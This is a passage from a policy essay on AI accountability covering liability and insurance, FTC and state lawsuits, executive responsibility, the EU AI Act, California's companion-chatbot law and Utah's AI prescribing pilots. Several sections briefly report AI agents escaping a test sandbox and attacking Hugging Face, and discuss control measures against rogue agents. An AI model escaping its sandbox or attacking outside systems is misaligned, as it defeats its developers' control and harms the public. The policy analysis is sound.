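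The jury would also need an estimate of the probability of catastrophe, and experts disagree widely about it. A jury given an estimate of 10% would calculate an award a thousand times larger than one given 0.01%. The method also works only if smaller accidents with the same cause happen before the large one. If a model behaved well until it was capable of doing enormous damage, courts would have no earlier case in which to award damages for the risk.

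Weil also wants courts to treat the development of dangerous AI systems like blasting with explosives, where the company pays for the harm however careful it was. That would make victims more likely to win. He would make insurance compulsory, with more cover required for more dangerous systems, so that victims could collect more.

Insurers could also act as private inspectors, since they don't want to pay claims, but compulsory insurance works properly only if victims can also win their lawsuits. If victims won half the time, an insurer covering the full $50 billion would expect to pay $250 million. It would therefore discount the premium by about that much for a company that took the precaution, which is still $50 million less than the precaution costs.

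Insurance may not be available at all. In the 1980s, uncertainty about liability left some makers of vaccines and aeroplanes, and even some day-care providers, unable to afford insurance or find anyone to sell it. The problem may be worse for AI. According to the November complaint, Anthropic told investors in its stock market filing that a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for the whole insurance industry to underwrite.

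American nuclear plants offer a partial model for AI liability. Each operator buys private insurance, and if the damages from an accident exceed that coverage, all the operators pay into a shared fund. The insurance and the fund together provide roughly $16 billion. A similar fund for AI would give developers a financial reason to care about one another's safety. But the nuclear scheme caps the operators' liability, so a large enough accident would still cause more harm than they are liable for.

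### Enforcing consumer law

Regulators can sometimes act before anyone is injured. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Karpf reports that Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC from 2021 until early 2025, thinks the agency could do much more to enforce the law against AI companies and make them liable for harm from their products.

The FTC's record supports Khan's view that the law already covers AI. In December 2023 it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years, after the company's system wrongly marked customers as likely shoplifters. In September 2024 it announced five cases over deceptive uses of AI or deceptive claims about it, including one against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer".

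The FTC has been less consistent since Khan left. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they protect children who use companion chatbots, but this inquiry carried no penalty. Three months later it cited the Trump administration's AI policy when it cancelled an order against Rytr, a company whose AI tool could write fake customer reviews. Different commissioners had imposed that order under Khan, applying the same statute.

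Even a determined FTC would have limited power to penalize companies or recover money for consumers. It generally can't fine a company for a first violation of the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices, only for breaking a later order or a specific rule. In 2021 the Supreme Court also took away its main method of getting money back for consumers.

State attorneys general have been more active. Eight of them sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). With Florida's suit from June, nine state courts are now due to consider many of the same claims. The main charge is that OpenAI told parents and other customers its products were safe when they were harmful. The states also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent, and Iowa has a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents.

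A deception claim avoids some of the difficulty the Raines face, because the state doesn't have to prove why a particular teenager died. It has to prove what the company said and that it was misleading, which it can often do from the company's own documents. But a company could comply with the law by promising less. If OpenAI stopped calling ChatGPT safe, it might defeat part of the claim without changing the model.

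Litigation is also slow. The attorneys general modelled much of their case on their litigation against Meta over children's use of social media, which they began in October 2023. In June 2026 a judge refused to end the Meta case before trial, a decision the California Attorney General celebrated in *Ahead of Meta Trial, Attorney General Bonta Secures Critical Win* (2026), and Meta settled in August. That took nearly three years, and by then many of the children concerned had grown up.

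Four nonprofits, including Public Citizen and the Irreplaceable Education Fund, filed the November complaint to prevent harm before it occurs. They asked a California court for an order against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Musk's AI business. They did not ask for damages. They write that the companies "must be stopped", and their evidence includes the executives' own warnings.

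If the plaintiffs won, a court could impose something close to a pause because of what named companies had done, a possibility that neither side of the debate usually considers. Their chances are probably poor. The California law they are using requires private plaintiffs to show that they themselves lost money or property, and a Law360 headline reads "Sue To Stop AI Armageddon? Not So Fast, Attys Say".

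### Making leaders answer personally

Giorgos Tsetis co-founded Nutrafol, which sells hair-growth supplements, and invests in AI companies including Anthropic and xAI. In *no one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, Tsetis (2026) writes that he would have been personally legally responsible if a supplement had hurt someone, and that worrying about this made him run the company better. He says personal liability made him look for problems that the tests on a safety checklist didn't cover. He thinks AI executives stand to make billions from decisions that carry no personal legal risk for them, and that company fines are "just another line item".

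Tsetis wants penalties for leaders who release a system they know to be seriously dangerous, ignore their safety teams, deny those teams the resources they need, or hide problems from regulators and the public. He would not punish executives for every failure, and he leaves open whether the penalties should be civil or criminal.

He overstates the gap a little. Under ordinary tort law, an executive who personally takes part in a wrong can be liable alongside the company. The Raines named Altman as a defendant. Tech Justice Law Project, which represented the family in the Garcia case, highlighted the judge's refusal to drop Character.AI's founders from the suit because of their personal involvement in the product. But companies usually pay their executives' legal costs and buy insurance against claims, so a civil judgment may cost a rich founder very little.

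The law that kept Tsetis awake goes further. Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, a prosecutor can win a conviction against an executive under the federal food and drug act, which covers supplements, without showing that the executive knew about the violation. The prosecutor only has to show that the executive had the authority to prevent or correct it and failed to do so. In the leading case, United States v. Park (1975), inspectors had found rats in a Baltimore warehouse belonging to Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the company's president, John Park, who was fined $250. Park had been told about the problem and had relied on subordinates to fix it.

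Later penalties have been heavier. Two executives of an Iowa egg company got three months in prison each after their eggs caused a salmonella outbreak in 2010. Three executives of Purdue, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, pleaded guilty in 2007 over the company's misleading marketing and paid $34.5 million between them. Their punishment evidently didn't change the company much, since Purdue pleaded guilty to federal crimes again in 2020 for conduct dating back to 2007.

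Prosecutors use the doctrine so rarely that nobody can say with much confidence how well it deters. It may mostly deter executives who, like Tsetis, have heard of it.

British banking rules assign responsibility to individual executives more systematically. After the 2008 financial crisis, investigators had trouble finding any executive who was responsible for the decisions that ruined the banks. Since 2016, under the Senior Managers Regime, each senior manager has had a written statement of their responsibilities, and regulators must approve the appointment. If the bank breaks the rules in that manager's area, regulators can punish the manager for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it. A senior manager whose reckless decision causes a bank to fail can go to prison for up to seven years.

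One of the few penalties so far followed a software failure at TSB, a British bank. In 2018 TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and many customers lost access to their money. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 they fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to make sure the supplier was ready. Five years is slow, but the regulators knew who was answerable because overseeing the technology was formally his job.

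In a regulator's 2020 review, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved behaviour. The firms were answering their own supervisor, so the figure deserves some caution. Fines on individuals have been rare, which could mean that managers have become more careful or that regulators find the cases hard to prove.

The British approach would have made a named person at OpenAI responsible for the sandbox before the agents escaped from it. It would not depend on how much the company could pay, so it is useful in the cases where the expected-liability calculation goes wrong. But a company might give the responsibility to a safety chief with no power to delay a release, and executives might stop putting their doubts in writing. The American doctrine handles the first problem reasonably well because it applies only to people who had the authority to act.

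### Trading liability away, or adding to it

In the Framework paper, Dean Ball proposes that governments license private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification would be optional, but as an incentive, a developer that met the standards would get protection from tort claims over what its customers did with its models. It would lose that protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

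Ball compares AI to the telephone network. Someone who loses money to a phone scam can't sue the phone company, and it would be strange to hold an electricity company responsible for every crime that uses electricity. Negligence depends on what harms a company could reasonably have foreseen, and Ball thinks there is no sensible limit to these for a technology that can help with almost anything people do. He also doubts that the tort system serves victims well. By his figures, they get only about half the money it awards, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal scheme for people injured by vaccines.

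The protection would not cover a developer's own accidents. In 2025, Ball gave the example of an OpenAI model that escapes during testing and starts defrauding strangers, and said few would dispute that OpenAI should be liable. The Hugging Face attack the next year closely resembled his example. The Florida State shooting was not an accident of this kind, so a certified OpenAI would probably be protected from that suit unless it had been grossly negligent. The Raine case is harder to classify because OpenAI says that Adam misused ChatGPT, while his parents say that it worked as designed.

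Leicht, in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, admires Ball's proposal but doubts that it would restrain a company that believed it was about to transform the world. Such a company might not care about future lawsuits, because it would expect the world to be unrecognisable by then, and it could decline certification. Leicht also worries that a government that relied on private certifiers would lose the expertise to step in itself. He adds that the bargain works only if companies still fear liability, which discourages anyone from improving a tort system that Ball considers close to a lottery.

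Amodei, whom Mowshowitz quotes, wants regulation in addition to liability, so his position rules out such an exchange. The earlier calculation supports him, because a regulator could require the $300 million precaution directly, whatever the company expected to pay in court. Liability would still matter for dangers the regulator had missed.

Amodei's version of liability is narrower than Weil's because the standard he describes is negligence. If a developer did everything a careful company could and its model still caused an accident, the victims would bear the cost unless they could show that the model was a defective product. Under Weil's rule for dangerous activities, the developer would pay.

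## Rules for products and uses

In the lawsuits over chatbots, courts examine a product only after someone has been hurt. Lawmakers can also write product rules, which apply before a company sells an AI system, and use-based rules, which apply when an organisation uses one. The European Union's AI Act contains both kinds of rules.

### The EU's scheme

The Act bans a short list of practices. For example, nobody may build a face-recognition database by scraping photographs from the internet, or use AI to read employees' emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons. Two more bans took effect on 2 December 2026, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator. They cover systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine for a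 banned practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Mills's *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (2026).

High-risk systems are legal but come with many duties. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, or because its intended use is on a list. The list covers eight areas, including hiring, credit, education, policing and border control. Most other systems are subject to light rules or none. Chatbot makers, for instance, must ensure that people know they are dealing with a machine.

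The Act divides the duties for high-risk systems between providers and deployers. The provider is the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, and is often not the developer of the model inside it. Developers of general-purpose models have a separate set of duties.

The timetable below follows the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026.

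| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models; most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including those on transparency; enforcement against developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | The two new bans |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit |
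| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products |

Companies originally had until 2 August 2026 to meet the duties for high-risk uses. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July, postponed the deadline by 16 months (White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*).

One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. A provider that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the Act. The bodies writing the standards missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo considers the high-risk rules excessive and complains that the EU bought itself time without fixing the problem (*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, 2026).

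### A hiring tool in 2028

Suppose that in early 2028, Elm, a fictional retailer in Vienna, receives 1,000 applications for 20 jobs. It ranks them with new software from Dogwood, a firm with 180 employees. Dogwood built the software on a model from Alder, the fictional developer with $40 billion in revenue.

| Company | Role under the Act | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | Developer of a general-purpose model | Tell Dogwood what the model can and can't do; publish a summary of the training data; evaluate and reduce systemic risks |
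| Dogwood | Provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks; check its data for bias; design the software so that people can oversee it; write instructions; register it; monitor it after sale and report serious incidents |
| Elm | Deployer | Follow the instructions; give trained staff the authority to overrule the software; keep its logs for at least six months; tell applicants about it; stop using it if it seems dangerous |

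Dogwood also has to assess whether the software complies with the Act before selling it. For hiring tools, it does this itself, with no outside inspector. Testing for bias can require sensitive information, since nobody can tell whether software disadvantages an ethnic group without knowing who belongs to it. The Omnibus gives companies a wider legal basis for using personal data to test for bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

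Suppose the software marks people down for gaps in employment, and that women, who sent half the applications, get only a fifth of the interviews. One of the rejected women knows that software ranked her, because Elm had to tell her. She can ask Elm to explain what part the software played in the decision, and she can complain to the national authority that enforces the Act.

To get compensation, she has to rely on older law. Under EU equality law, once she shows facts that suggest discrimination, Elm has to prove that it didn't discriminate, and it can't avoid liability by blaming the software. Elm might then try to recover the money from Dogwood under their contract.

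Suing Dogwood herself would be harder. New EU product liability rules treat software as a product if it goes on sale after 9 December 2026, but they cover injuries, damaged property and lost data, not discrimination. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to sue over AI.

The authority can do something the applicant can't, which is to make Dogwood fix the software for every employer that uses it. It can also fine either company for breaking its duties. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, but for small and medium-sized firms it is whichever is lower. If Dogwood's turnover is €40 million and Elm's is €2 billion:

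Dogwood: 3% × €40 million = €1.2 million

Elm: 3% × €2 billion = €60 million

The company that built the flaw into the software therefore faces a much smaller maximum fine than the company that bought the software, although the authority could fine Elm only if Elm broke a duty of its own.

This approach comes close to what critics of the pause debate ask for, because each company is accountable for particular conduct. But none of the high-risk duties apply yet, so until December 2027 an applicant in Vienna has to rely on equality law and data protection law. Even after that, the duties won't cover a tool that was already on the market unless its design changes significantly.

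### California's rule for companion chatbots

California's SB 243 is a much narrower product rule. It applies to companion chatbots, which can meet a person's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. Governor Newsom signed it in October 2025, a year after Megan Garcia sued over her son's death, and it took effect in January 2026. As signed, it requires the operator of such a chatbot to:

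- tell users that it is artificial, if a reasonable person might think otherwise;
- maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including referrals to crisis services;
- remind users it knows to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that they aren't talking to a human;
- take reasonable steps to keep sexually explicit images away from those minors;
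- report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention every year, starting in July 2027.

An operator without a suicide protocol must not let its chatbot talk to users. In effect, this rule pauses one product until its operator meets a condition.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for a court order, legal fees, and the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. They don't have to wait for an attorney general to act or establish that a chatbot is a product. New York's law on companion chatbots, by contrast, leaves enforcement to the attorney general, who can seek up to $15,000 a day.

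SB 243 still has some of the weaknesses of the laws on frontier developers. The operator writes its own suicide protocol and doesn't need anyone to approve it. The extra protection for minors applies only when the operator knows a user's age, so the operator has a reason not to ask. A family would also have to show that the violation caused the injury, and proving that a missing reminder led to a death would be very hard.

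### Setting the pace in medicine

Rules on use can also control how quickly AI takes over a task. In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from a company called Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne without a visit to a doctor. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of oversight:

| Patients | What a physician does |
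|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews the AI's decisions afterwards |
| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample |

The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin. That rules out isotretinoin, a capsule for severe acne that can cause serious birth defects.

Utah relaxed its own rules for one company, Nolla, for twelve months. The agency that regulates the profession has to sign such an agreement along with the state's AI office (Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*). The contract for the acne pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), bars Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm. Patients who suffer physical harm keep their right to sue under any law the agreement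 doesn't waive. The agreement therefore provides for both a controlled pace and company accountability for the results.

The stages are rather short for catching rare mistakes. If each patient gets one prescription and a physician notices every error, the chance of seeing at least one is:

chance = 1 − (1 − error rate)^number of patients

If 1 in every 200 prescriptions had a harmful error, physicians would have a 39% chance of seeing at least one in the first 100 patients and a 92% chance by the 500th. If the rate were 1 in 5,000, the chance by the 500th patient would be only 10%. Such a low chance of catching an error seems tolerable for skin creams, but a pilot for heart drugs ought to run its early stages for longer.

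An earlier Utah pilot had already caused a dispute over who should decide how fast to proceed. Since January 2026, AI from the company Doctronic has renewed prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes. Physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and then a random sample of about 10%, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that in April the state's medical licensing board recommended suspending the pilot.

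Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter. State officials replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The board had the medical expertise but couldn't stop the programme, and in October the state added three more pilots, for acne, prescription refills and pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026)).

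On 24 November Utah's AI office published a draft of a permanent law. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that the draft would divide clinical AI into three classes. Assistive systems take no clinical action until a clinician decides. Directive systems act before a clinician reviews the action, but follow an approved written protocol. Autonomous systems diagnose, treat or prescribe without meaningful review. The draft defines meaningful review as a licensed clinician evaluating the specific output for the specific patient before the output reaches the patient. The company would be responsible as a healthcare provider and could still face malpractice claims.

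### The case for regulating use

Narayanan and Kapoor, who criticised the 2023 letter for ignoring present harms, have written the most detailed defence of regulating use. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people stayed in control. They think AI's benefits and risks come mainly from deployment. If so, how fast hospitals, banks and employers come to rely on AI models matters more than how fast developers improve them.

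"AI as Normal Technology" argues that the speed of deployment is already limited wherever mistakes have serious consequences. Its example is a tool from the medical software company Epic that was meant to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. It had learned to check whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly relying on the doctor's own diagnosis. Failures like this give hospitals good reason to adopt AI slowly, and regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration can slow them further.

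Regulators can also respond to a new danger in one field without halting the technology everywhere. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced new circuit breakers, which stop trading when prices move too sharply. This is also a pause, but it applies to a particular use and begins when something goes wrong.

Another argument is that harm depends on context, which a model often lacks. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is a shop or a fraudster, so Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the effort into email filters, secure browsers and staff training. They would guard against bioweapons mainly by controlling the materials and equipment an attacker needs.

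Existing regulators also have experience in particular fields. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) notes that American agencies had been applying rules on employment, credit and housing to predictive software for years before ChatGPT. But regulators designed many of their tools for that software and will need new ones for generative AI. An agency can check fairly easily whether a scoring program rejects more women than men, but a chatbot is harder to check because its answer may change whenever a recruiter rewords the question.

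Narayanan and Kapoor added a political argument in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026. They argue that limits on releasing models restrict companies because of what other people might do with their products. The limits also gain little time, since openly available models are only months behind the best ones. If a government relied on them and someone then found a cheaper way to train models, society would have few other defences. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather spend the effort on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, for example by securing hospitals and power grids.

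A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, notes that the original essay opposes aggressive AI safety laws but not laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

### Uses that nobody listed

A general-purpose model has more uses than any regulator can list, and lawmakers tend to add a use only after it has hurt people. California wrote its chatbot law after teenagers had died. Companion chatbots aren't on the EU's high-risk list. The Commission can add uses only within the list's eight existing areas, so adding companion chatbots would probably take new legislation.

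A list of high-risk uses can also cover too much. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that use-based rules burden far too many organisations. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that labelling all of hiring "high-risk" may be a mistake, because a program that makes the final decision is far more dangerous than one that turns scanned documents into text. The Act partly addresses this problem by exempting narrow procedural tasks, so the scanning program would probably be exempt, but a program that profiles applicants would still be covered.

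Mills (2026) explains in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that, under the Act, a deployer that repurposes someone else's system for a high-risk use also takes on the provider's duties. If Elm used an ordinary chatbot to rank its applicants, Elm could become the provider of a hiring tool. This closes the gap in law, but Elm couldn't examine Alder's training data, and the authority might never learn that a recruiter had pasted 1,000 applications into a chat window.

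New York City has had a similar problem with its law requiring employers that use hiring software to publish a bias audit. When Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for a 2024 study, they found only 18 published audits. The others hadn't necessarily broken the law, because employers have a lot of freedom to decide whether it covers their software, and outsiders can't easily check those decisions.

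The best reply to the problem of lists is that some laws don't need a list because they prohibit the harm itself. Equality law, for example, prohibits discrimination in hiring whether the employer uses a chatbot, a spreadsheet or a manager's judgment. Lawmakers who write rules this way don't have to predict the technology, but the victim then has to find out what happened.

### Passing responsibility to the deployer

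If the law binds only the user of an AI system, the developer can sell a flawed model and leave its customers to deal with the consequences. A large bank might negotiate a contract that protects it, but a small clinic probably has to accept the developer's terms.

The security expert Bruce Schneier, whom Pixel Envy's *A.I. and Liability* quotes, argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, which would make the deployer liable for what they do. An employer is responsible for what its staff write or sign, and Schneier thinks that excusing the employer when AI does the same work would reward it for replacing its staff. Holding the deployer liable is also simpler for victims, who usually know which company they dealt with.

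interface's *AI Agent Classification*, from a European think tank, argues that responsibility should move towards developers as agents become more autonomous and users lose control of them. It cites Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which shifts liability from the person in the car to the manufacturer or software developer once the car is autonomous enough. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about the opposite mistake, in which a model's developer has to prevent harm in settings it could never have known about.

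These positions are easier to reconcile than they look if each company is responsible for the failures it could have prevented. Elm would be responsible for ignoring the instructions, Dogwood for not testing its rankings, and Alder for hiding a known flaw. Responsibility is harder to assign when each company could have done a little more and none had all the relevant information.

Courts have refused to let some suppliers hand all the responsibility to their customers. After more than 100 job rejections, Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many American employers use to screen applicants. He alleges discrimination by race, age and disability. In 2024 a federal judge let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. In 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an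 automated decision under data protection law if a bank relies heavily on the score.

### Before there is a product

Use-based rules are least effective against harm that occurs during training or testing, such as the attack on Hugging Face. The AI Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models may cover some of these incidents, but the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds important limits in the Act's reporting duty. It argues that regulators must interpret the duty in light of its purpose, or similar incidents will go unreported. The paper's other examples include an attack on the software repository RubyGems in May 2026.

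In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) revise part of their position. They admit that they paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, and were "too confident that companies would take basic control precautions". They now want policymakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. They also want standards for how the companies are run, which they describe as a key way to pace frontier AI development.

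They still reject the idea that rogue agents are bound to be catastrophic. They argue that known methods of control, such as better security around the agents, would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, and that the public found out about such behaviour while the agents were still far from able to do serious harm. They think extra money would do more good in research on controlling agents than on alignment, though they accept that control will get harder as agents improve.

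Accepting standards for how a developer is run is a large concession, because those standards are company-based rules. It means that even the leading defenders of regulating use no longer think regulating use is enough by itself. They still disagree with people who want a pause, mostly about whether dangerous behaviour will keep showing up early, while it is still fairly harmless. The incidents of 2026 fit the expectation that it will, but they can't show that a more capable model would be as bad at hiding what it was doing.

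Resilience also requires competent government. In their May essay, Narayanan and Kapoor admit that decades of accumulated vetoes and procedure have weakened the American state, and that it has done little to build resilience so far. The EU has a detailed law and a large civil service, but still had to postpone its rules on hiring software because the standards weren't finished.
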